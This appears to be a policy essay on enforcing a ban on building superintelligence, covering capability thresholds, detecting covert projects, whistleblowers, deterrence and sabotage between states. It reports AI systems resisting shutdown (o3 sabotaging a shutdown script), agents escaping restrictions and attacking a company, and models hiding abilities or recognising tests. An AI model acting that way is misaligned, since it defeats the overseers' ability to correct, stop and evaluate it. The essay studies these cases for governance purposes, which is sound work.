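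Techniques such as better prompts and access to tools can improve a finished model a lot without expensive retraining. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that most of the techniques they studied helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold one. If a law covered any system that someone could easily turn into a superintelligence, testers would have to anticipate techniques that nobody had invented yet.

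A model might also hide an ability. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. But the researchers knew which skill was missing and could supply correct answers, whereas nobody could write demonstrations of a skill that no human has.

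Models are fairly good at recognising tests. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as likelier about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could test a model without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the questions. This would make it harder for the company to train its model on the answers, but the model could still recognise the test.

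Researchers are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled human. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In September, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, 14 months after the best model had solved about 5% of an earlier version. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test, an inspector cannot use it to tell a model just past the legal limit from one far beyond it.

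### Do unexplained gains reveal hidden research?

Tests could also help inspectors enforce a research ban. If inspectors know how much compute and data went into a model, they can predict roughly how well it would perform if built with approved methods. If it performs much better, its developer might have used an undeclared method. For example, if methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that performs as though it had used ten times its declared compute shows about two years of unexplained progress.

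Smaller gains would be hard to notice. If the predictions could be off by a factor of two, they could miss about eight months of secret research at the same rate. A model might also beat the predictions for innocent reasons, such as better data or test questions that appeared in its training text. DeepSeek-V3 would probably have been flagged because it took so little compute to train, even though DeepSeek had published a detailed account of its methods.

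This kind of test would mainly threaten a company that used a forbidden method in a product it sold. A covert project might sell only a weakened version of its model, to make money without attracting attention.

### How early does the law have to apply?

If a law banned only finished superintelligence, nobody could break it until the disaster it was meant to prevent was already possible. Police might be unable to switch the system off, and the threat of prison would not deter it. Even a check before release could come too late. The American bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was still testing them.

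A workable law must therefore set its threshold at a precursor, an ability that models reach before the dangerous one. How much earlier depends on how fast models improve, how often officials test them, how long officials take to act and how much the tests underestimate the models. Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins when models can do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the length of tasks models can do, known as their time horizon, has been doubling roughly every four months. If officials test models every six months and need another six months to stop a project, the horizon could grow eightfold in that year. If the tests also reveal only half of a model's true horizon, the threshold has to be 16 times lower than the danger point, at about 10 hours.

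Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that level by the spring of 2026. If danger began only at tasks taking a working year, about 2,000 hours, the threshold would be 125 hours, far above what METR's tasks can measure. A ban that slowed progress would ease the problem. If AI improved at a tenth of its recent speed, the threshold for the month-long task would rise to about 68 hours. These thresholds assume that success on mostly software tasks is a measure of danger, and nobody knows how closely the two are related.

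Both bills would let officials act faster than a court can. Tom's Guide reports that the proposed American department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. In ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction when a model's skills approached a level that threatened British security, even if its developer had broken no rule. The direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it.

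### How today's models would fare

ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to treat four skills as precursors: attacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the model can use it with little meaningful human direction. The draft would make it a crime to do work designed to produce a "material improvement" in these skills, which means one that an expert would consider meaningful. It would not set a maximum level of skill.

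This avoids having to prove that a model can't do something, because testers would only have to compare it with an earlier one. But it is unclear what they should compare a brand-new model with. If the standard is the best existing model, a company could legally catch up with its rivals. If it is the company's own previous model, a small firm could break the law by building something weaker than products already on sale.

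Current models have at least one of the four skills. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the restrictions on them, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would not require OpenAI to destroy those models merely because they could hack. But if the company's next model were meaningfully better at breaking into computers, the draft would presume that developing it had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or acted unreasonably.

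The same announcement described the American ban as covering systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Some older models would have fallen under that description. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. According to the sponsors' later release, in the Orlando Advocate, the new department would instead supervise the removal of such abilities.

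Automated AI research is a separate precursor in ControlAI's draft, and pursuing it intentionally would carry the same maximum sentence as building superintelligence. The offence covers trying to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and shape its goals, designs or methods, unless a person has specified or approved these before each important stage. It might cover some of the work that Claude led at Anthropic in August under human supervision. That work could be illegal if Claude chose the method and the supervisor saw only the result, but it would probably be legal if she approved Claude's plan first.

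Companies would therefore have a strong reason to make approval quick. The draft's definitions of the four skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its passage on automated research has no such wording, so a supervisor might satisfy that passage by clicking a button. Real scrutiny would cost more because it would require many reviewers. If all of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform were doing AI research, and a person had to spend one minute per hour checking a decision for each agent, the company would need 500 people reviewing decisions at all times.

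The rule on acquiring money would affect ordinary businesses most. A small company that trained an agent to run an online shop, from choosing the stock to paying suppliers, would be trying to improve an AI system's ability to earn money without human direction. ControlAI's draft would treat that as helping to develop superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The Home Secretary would also have to regulate skills that might carry over to the four on the list, and general programming ability carries over to hacking. A rule strict enough to give early warning would therefore stop much of the ordinary AI development that a capability-based ban is supposed to allow.

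## How would a violation be found if it needs no large data centre?

A search for hardware would not find every AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the others. Around a million would still be unaccounted for, which is enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 H100s if each chip matched an H100. Once one such cluster is enough to build a superintelligence, inspectors have to look for signs of the project other than its hardware.

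### What would violators leave behind?

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project with very good security, whose existence inspectors may not suspect. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which the authorities already know and which generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or other researcher with little money, who may break the law out of conviction.

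A state project has to take skilled people out of their jobs and pay, house and guard them. Officials have to discuss it, so foreign agencies may overhear them or recruit one of them. But the project publishes nothing and does not need to sell anything, so outsiders will not see its results until the state chooses to reveal them.

A company leaves far more evidence. It keeps code, experiment logs, contracts and accounts, and its staff talk to friends at other companies. It also has to sell products, and inspectors can ask questions if a new one performs much better than approved methods should allow.

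A handful of rogue researchers may need no payroll or outside money. They are more likely to give themselves away in public, because people who break a law on principle often want others to know. Scher expects some to publish their findings or organise events. The IAEA already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could search it for signs of banned AI research.

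In June 2026, Scher published a catalogue of 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban. Eight are meant to find covert projects, 12 to monitor organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews, inspections and reviews of a company's code can all work without a complete list of the world's chips, which the chip checks need.

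### Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower schemes as highly feasible for governments to set up within a year. Large AI projects have many potential informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built the data centres and many suppliers' staff.

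Scher models payments to informants on a programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports. Informants can remain anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation. The programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

A similar scheme could pay an AI company's employees a great deal. ControlAI's draft bill would allow a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or $2 billion for a company with sales of $20 billion. At the SEC's percentages, an informant would receive $200 million to $600 million of that maximum fine. But a government running a secret project would not fine itself, so other governments would have to pay the reward from their own budgets. Scher and colleagues note that a country might see such rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

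People who report on their own government also need somewhere safe to live. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Article X of the MIRI draft would require member countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and arrange a safe route out. A government that punished a whistleblower would break the agreement. An American law of 1949 set a precedent for offering asylum by letting the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year, along with their immediate families.

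An employee under surveillance may be unable to contact inspectors safely. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send all relevant staff to an office that inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Staff could also check the company's declarations about their own work, and might notice a false statement without knowing about the whole violation. This would work for a declared company, but a secret state project would not send its staff to the office.

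Leaders can also order people to report violations. In 1973, James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told all employees to report any activities that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Their replies filled nearly 700 pages. Scher suggests that heads of government give similar orders about AI and make clear that nobody may join a prohibited project, even if a superior tells them to. Such orders would help most where staff believed the leader meant them, and least where the leader had started the project.

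### Intelligence gathering and interviews

Intelligence agencies would start with people and organisations they already considered likely to break the ban. They could intercept communications, look for payments for chips or staff, and recruit informants. American and Russian arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by technical means such as satellites, and forbade interference with this monitoring. Scher and colleagues copy the idea into Article X. They expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large project, but are less confident that it would notice a few researchers using common hardware.

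Finding people nobody suspects is harder. A nuclear programme needs uranium and industrial plant, whereas the only notable physical traces of AI research are its chips and data centres. Police could use sting operations, in which an undercover officer offers someone illegal work or tries to rent chips from them for a forbidden project. This might catch people before they found a real project to join. But accepting a fake offer shows only that someone is willing, and officers could tempt people who would otherwise never have broken the law.

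Lie detectors would add little. In 2003, the National Research Council calculated the results of polygraph testing at a hypothetical agency with 10 spies among its 10,000 employees. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal might be worth following up. But at the same error rate, testing the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences would put more than 11,000 innocent people under suspicion.

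Even without a machine, inspectors can learn from interviews by comparing answers. The interviews with Iraqi scientists showed that a single denial means little when the speaker's government is listening. But to hide a violation from inspectors who interview 20 people separately, all 20 have to remember the same false account of who did what and when. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list so that inspectors could not use the interviews to seek trade secrets. The method is weaker for smaller projects because inspectors have fewer accounts to compare.

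### Inspections at short notice

Article X would also allow *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host government would have 24 hours to let them in. Until then, officials from another member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The draft has a serious weakness: the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. Blocking an inspection is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the article is modelled. There, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

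Even so, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, although governments have accused one another of breaking it. A government that requests one risks revealing what its spies know, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect a request to inspect its own sites in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but there is no record of how well it works.

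The IAEA's experience suggests that even a refused inspection can be informative. In 1993, after receiving intelligence from member countries, the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal made other governments more suspicious, but it did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

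Police could use ordinary search warrants against companies and rogue researchers. Scher suggests having an international judge approve the warrants, with the host country consenting to the judge's appointment, so that local officials could not protect a favoured company. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may turn up notes even if no experiment is running. But officials need a reason to search a particular home or office, and they may never have one for a small group.

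### Checking a company's code

Automated code review is probably the best way to monitor a company that has declared itself. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. For example, it might report that a program contained a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the program. Companies already use similar tools, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot, to look for mistakes and security problems.

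Inspectors could manage the number of false alarms. Suppose a company makes 20,000 changes to its code each week, two of them are violations, and the reviewing system catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of permitted changes. Inspectors would receive about 200 false alarms a week, along with usually one or two real violations. A few specialists could check them all. Some cases would be as hard to judge as the hospital team's optimiser.

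It would be harder to prove that the company had submitted all its code. Scher mentions a signed record that inspectors could audit later, which would make the code difficult to alter afterwards. The reviewing system would also have to be hard to trick and able to recognise a new method.

Code review works better alongside whistleblowers than alone. To keep a project out of review, managers would usually have to involve programmers, security staff and whoever allocates the chips, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues make the same point about monitoring hardware, arguing that each attempt to defeat a technical check means more people know the secret. A generally law-abiding company would have trouble finding enough employees willing to take part. But a state could choose loyal employees, and a group of friends would not have to submit its code to anyone.

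### What exposed secret weapons programmes?

Governments have used most of these methods, though not automated code review, to look for secret weapons. The table compares four real programmes with the false alarm over Iraq. The durations are approximate, because intelligence agencies often suspected a programme years before they could prove it existed.

| Case | Size | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
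|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 50 institutes and factories, five military sites and tens of thousands of staff | About 15 years before an insider revealed its scale | Defectors in 1989 and 1992 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | Several thousand staff | About 10 years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
| Khan's network | A few dozen main participants, with suppliers in more than a dozen countries | About 17 years from the public, but less from Western intelligence | Informants, surveillance and a seized shipment |
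| Libya's nuclear programme | A small technical team that bought most of its equipment | About 6 years after it began buying from Khan | Intelligence on Khan's network and the same shipment |
| Iraq in 2003 | No active nuclear programme | Nothing to hide | Searches after the invasion showed that the alarm was false |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a huge programme kept secret. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, many of its institutes worked under civilian cover, some as part of Biopreparat, a supposedly ordinary pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

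Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and gave many more details. Western agencies had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they had not known how extensively.

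Regular inspections missed Iraq's nuclear programme. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear site, about twice a year. They checked the material Iraq had declared, while scientists worked secretly in other buildings there. After the Gulf War, a defector described equipment for enriching uranium with large magnets. In June 1991, inspectors with much wider powers photographed trucks carrying some of it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The defector and the inspectors found what satellites and routine visits had missed, but the inspectors had those powers only because Iraq had lost the war.

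Khan's network was much smaller, but it depended on foreign workshops, shipping companies and customers. American and British agencies recruited informants and tracked its business for several years. In October 2003, they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States, and it announced in December that it was giving up its weapons. Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. His network had operated for many years, which suggests a few dozen people can keep a secret for a long time even when they have to deal with outsiders.

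Informants can raise false alarms, as one did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball had sought asylum in Germany and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The American government used his account in its case for war, although no American official had interviewed him before the invasion. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. A scheme offering asylum and large rewards would tempt others to do the same. Baker and colleagues would pay only after investigators had confirmed a report by other means, but Curveball wanted asylum and the fall of Saddam Hussein, so withholding money might not have stopped him.

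The agencies also missed programmes that did exist. According to a Pentagon study described in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*, American officials learned of a Syrian reactor only when Israel told them, and of a North Korean enrichment plant only when the North Koreans showed it to a visiting Stanford professor.

A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science website, is more positive, having compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War and concluded that Western agencies had a remarkably good record of tracking the spread of nuclear weapons technology. He says agencies can judge a country's ability to build a bomb if they know what technology and materials it has. They would have much less evidence if a covert AI project needed only a few people and common hardware.

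These cases are also limited because historians can study only secrets that came out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that probably few nuclear programmes have stayed secret for good. Governments often want rivals to know about a bomb so that it will deter them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. In 1993, for example, South Africa's president revealed that his country had built nuclear bombs and dismantled them. A government trying to build a superintelligence has less reason to announce it early, because rivals could still stop the project. Past programmes may therefore make detection look easier than it would be under an AI ban.

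### How much does the size of a project matter?

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of how secrets get out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could have lasted. As *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* explains, the model gives each participant a small, constant chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people keep the secret for *t* years, the chance that it gets out is

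1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

As long as the whole group's yearly risk of exposure is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on the number of people (*N*) multiplied by the number of years (*t*). Ten people can then keep a secret for a hundred years at about the same risk as a thousand people keeping it for one.

The Soviet case gives a rough value for *p*. Biopreparat had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens, and about 15 years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection. Assuming 1,500 experts throughout, that is one defection in 22,500 person-years. This rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single event, and it may be unusually low because the Soviet Union guarded its borders and punished traitors severely. The table therefore also includes results for participants who are 100 times more likely to expose the project.

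| People who know about the project | Chance of exposure within five years at the Soviet rate | Chance at 100 times the Soviet rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 200 | 4% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 35% | 99% |

A company would probably be closer to the higher rate, since its employees can change jobs, speak to journalists and collect rewards. If 200 of them knew about a violation, it would probably come out within a year or two. A state that could isolate its researchers and threaten their families might keep a project of the same size secret for much longer. Rewards and asylum would help most against a state project like this, because they could raise the chance that someone leaves and talks.

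The model assumes that people act independently, which is least realistic for small groups. Ten researchers who have known one another for years may be far more loyal than ten strangers, or they may quarrel and expose the project. The model also leaves out foreign spying. An intelligence agency that had intercepted a project's messages would not need anyone to change sides.

Some estimates of detection assume a much larger project. According to a comment on its blog, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project under Plan A a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to succeed. That project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the estimate is right, it is of little use for judging whether ten people with 16 chips would be found, since they would have no power station to conceal and few suppliers to deal with.

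Police have sometimes taken many years to find someone working alone. Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, made bombs in a Montana cabin and sent or planted them for 17 years while the FBI ran one of its largest investigations. Agents identified him only after newspapers printed his essay against modern technology in 1995 and his brother recognised the ideas and style. Every attack had left physical evidence, whereas a rogue AI researcher might do nothing visible until the system was finished.

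Scher expects rogue researchers to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. A ban would therefore rely mainly on the difficulty of the research to stop them, since the chance of catching them might be small. That protection would weaken if they could download a model that could do much of the research.

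## Can the threat of punishment deter someone from building superintelligence?

A government does not need to catch every violator if the fear of punishment stops most people from trying. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a person weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a smuggler expects to make £1,000 and has a 10% chance of getting caught, only a fine above £10,000 should deter him. By this reasoning, a government could halve the number of police, double the fines and have no more crime than before.

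In practice, the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence, according to *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the evidence by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply. By contrast, one study that Nagin reviewed found that California's threat of 25 years to life for a third serious offence reduced arrests among people with two such convictions by only about a fifth. Most of this research concerns street crime, and people able to build a superintelligence may think further ahead than robbers do. But the bills in Britain and the United States already threaten life or 20 years in prison, so legislators have little room to make the sentences harsher.

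### Why punishment has to come first

The law often lets people take risks and makes them pay if something goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that this approach, called liability, has the advantage when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator would. It is also cheap, because courts act only after an accident. But it fails when the harm exceeds what the person responsible can pay, or when that person would probably escape a lawsuit. A company with £10 million has no more to lose from a £1 billion accident than from a £10 million one. In such cases, Shavell argued, governments need rules that apply before any harm occurs.

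Superintelligence would meet both of his conditions for failure. No developer could compensate the world for a catastrophe, and if the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. If the developer instead kept control of it, he might be more powerful than the police. Either way, a violator has no reason to fear punishment after he succeeds, so the law can deter him only if he might be caught before he finishes.

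Let P be that chance, L what the violator loses if the authorities catch him, and G what he expects to gain if he finishes. In Becker's terms, the threat deters him only if

P × L > (1 − P) × G.

If P is 50%, the loss has to be greater than the gain. If P is 10%, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain, which is hard to achieve when some people expect superintelligence to bring them immense wealth or power.

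### How shorter projects escape detection

Suppose inspectors detect a covert project at a constant rate *h*, and that the project takes *T* months. The chance that they find it before it finishes is

1 − e^(−*hT*).

If inspectors have a 5% chance of detecting a project each month, they have a 70% chance of catching a 24-month project before it finishes, but only a 26% chance of catching a 6-month project. To have a 70% chance of catching the shorter project, they would have to detect violations at four times the rate.

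Falling compute requirements shorten projects in this way. In the earlier examples, a violator's hidden chips needed two years to complete the training run when it first became feasible. If the compute required then fell by two-thirds each year, the same chips could finish much sooner.

| Years after the run first became feasible | Length of the run | Chance of detection before completion | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
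|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 70% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 8 months | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.7 months | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.9 months | 4% | 22 |

The table counts only the training run. A violator would also need time to recruit people, obtain chips and test methods, and better algorithms might not shorten that work. If that work took a year, the chance of detection would never fall below 45%. But a violator could use better algorithms to train with a third as many chips instead of finishing three times as fast. *T* would then stay the same, but *h* would probably fall, because a smaller project leaves less to find.

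Inspectors also have to detect the project early enough for governments to stop it. The *response window* is the time between detecting a violation and the point at which nobody can stop it. If governments need two months to act, a discovery in the last two months comes too late. This lowers the chance of detecting the project in time from 70% to 67% for the 24-month project, and from 26% to 18% for the 6-month one.

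### Who is easiest to deter?

The threat of punishment should deter a violator's helpers more than the violator. An engineer on a salary or a dealer who sells 16 chips gains very little if the project succeeds, so even a modest chance of prison may outweigh the money. This is a good reason to punish helpers, as ControlAI's draft bill would. But a project that needs fewer chips and staff also has fewer helpers to deter.

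Very heavy sentences for early steps toward superintelligence can weaken the deterrent against later ones. In 1970, the economist George Stigler pointed out that if the law punishes a minor crime as harshly as a serious one, a criminal who has committed the minor crime has no reason to stop short of the serious one. Under ControlAI's draft, a researcher who had intentionally pursued automated AI research would already face a possible life sentence. He could reason that he might as well go on to build a superintelligence, especially if success would put him beyond the law.

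Governments could avoid this by reducing the sentence for anyone who stops and confesses. Since 1993, the American Justice Department has given automatic immunity to the first company that reports a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins and meets certain conditions. A similar offer under a ban would give each member of a secret project a reason to report it before a colleague did, which would also make detection more likely. The offer would appeal less to people who had joined out of conviction.

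### Why a pause between rivals gets harder to enforce

No court can imprison a state, so its leaders mainly have to fear how other states will respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a 36-month pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep acquiring chips. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader can respond by restarting its own programme, but must do so before the follower catches up. Gan also calls this time the response window, but counts it from when the cheating begins, so it includes the time needed to notice.

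At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is twice its original lag because it makes about four-fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. But the follower gains chips throughout the pause. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, even though neither country's AI has improved.

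As the window shrinks, the two countries have to monitor each other more intensively to deter cheating. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed, because the model uses the same detection formula as the example above. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for it.

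The table shows how much the date depends on the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both sides would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader's ability to cheat also grows with its compute | 12.4 |
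| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research and prove it | 25.5 |

The 31.8-month figure is also the end of the period the model can describe, because after that the pause would finish before a cheating follower could catch up. The 12.4-month figure assumes that the leader would gain a decisive advantage by secretly making as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of full-speed development. In the main example, the time available to respond to cheating by the leader is instead fixed at 12 months.

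These dates depend on values Gan chose, so they are not forecasts. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The model also treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. Gan's more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks if compute keeps growing. A ban that stopped AI chip production would remove that cause, but better methods could also shorten the time by letting a cheat do more with the chips it already had.

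In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably stopping it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters the follower would have only a 32% chance of catching it in time. The average payoff from cheating is then 2.5 (a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2), the same as from complying, so a government that compares the payoffs has no reason to cheat. But a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the two countries would be willing to pay for. This is a serious problem if one superintelligence could kill everyone.

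### Sanctions and sabotage

The only penalty in Gan's model is a renewed race, but governments could also threaten to cut off a violator's trade or freeze its assets. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues counted sanctions as at least partly successful in 34% of the cases they studied for the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined 40 successes on an earlier version of their list and agreed with only five. Sanctions also tend to take effect slowly, whereas a short project could be over in months. Governments may also lift them once a violator has succeeded. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in May 1998, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

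Sabotage can stop a project before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. States would make these steps clear in advance so that none mistook a limited attack for the start of a war.

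The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers will not attack each other because the victim would retaliate. Under MAIM, states would instead attack a rival's project before the system was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM, so it would be safer to agree on rules first. They hope MAIM would delay dangerous development for some years, until states could move to a more stable system based on verification.

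Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested using fully automated AI research as the red line. But AI is taking over research gradually, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The state might also need very little time to go from automated research to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas a rival's automated research might go unseen.

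There is also disagreement about how much sabotage could achieve. Developers keep backups, so they could restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that the essay describes, American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged and slowed each other's projects, but neither stopped the other. The exercises are weak evidence, since the players and the rules determine the result.

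Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that even successful sabotage may be a weak threat, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. Sabotage would at worst take away the project, which the state would also lose by giving it up. In the formula above, L is then no more than the money and time already spent, so almost any chance of success could make the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. To deter the state, those measures would have to threaten something other than the project.

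A state might not dare to carry out such an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. If attitudes did change, governments would be more willing to attack, including when they were wrong about what a rival was doing.

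A government could easily misjudge whether a rival is building superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistaking this for a superintelligence project, and attacking. They might also miss a new algorithm that mattered far more than the chips, as DeepSeek's R1 apparently surprised them. If each government knows that the other might attack on poor evidence, each has a reason to attack first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence by threat of sabotage would be stable only if both sides could see enough of each other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

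Others at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making American AI harder to disrupt. That conflicts with MAIM, under which states would deliberately leave their projects vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their territory when they limited missile defences in 1972. Resilience might make war less likely, but it would make it harder to stop a government that broke a ban.

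### What is left to threaten without a large facility?

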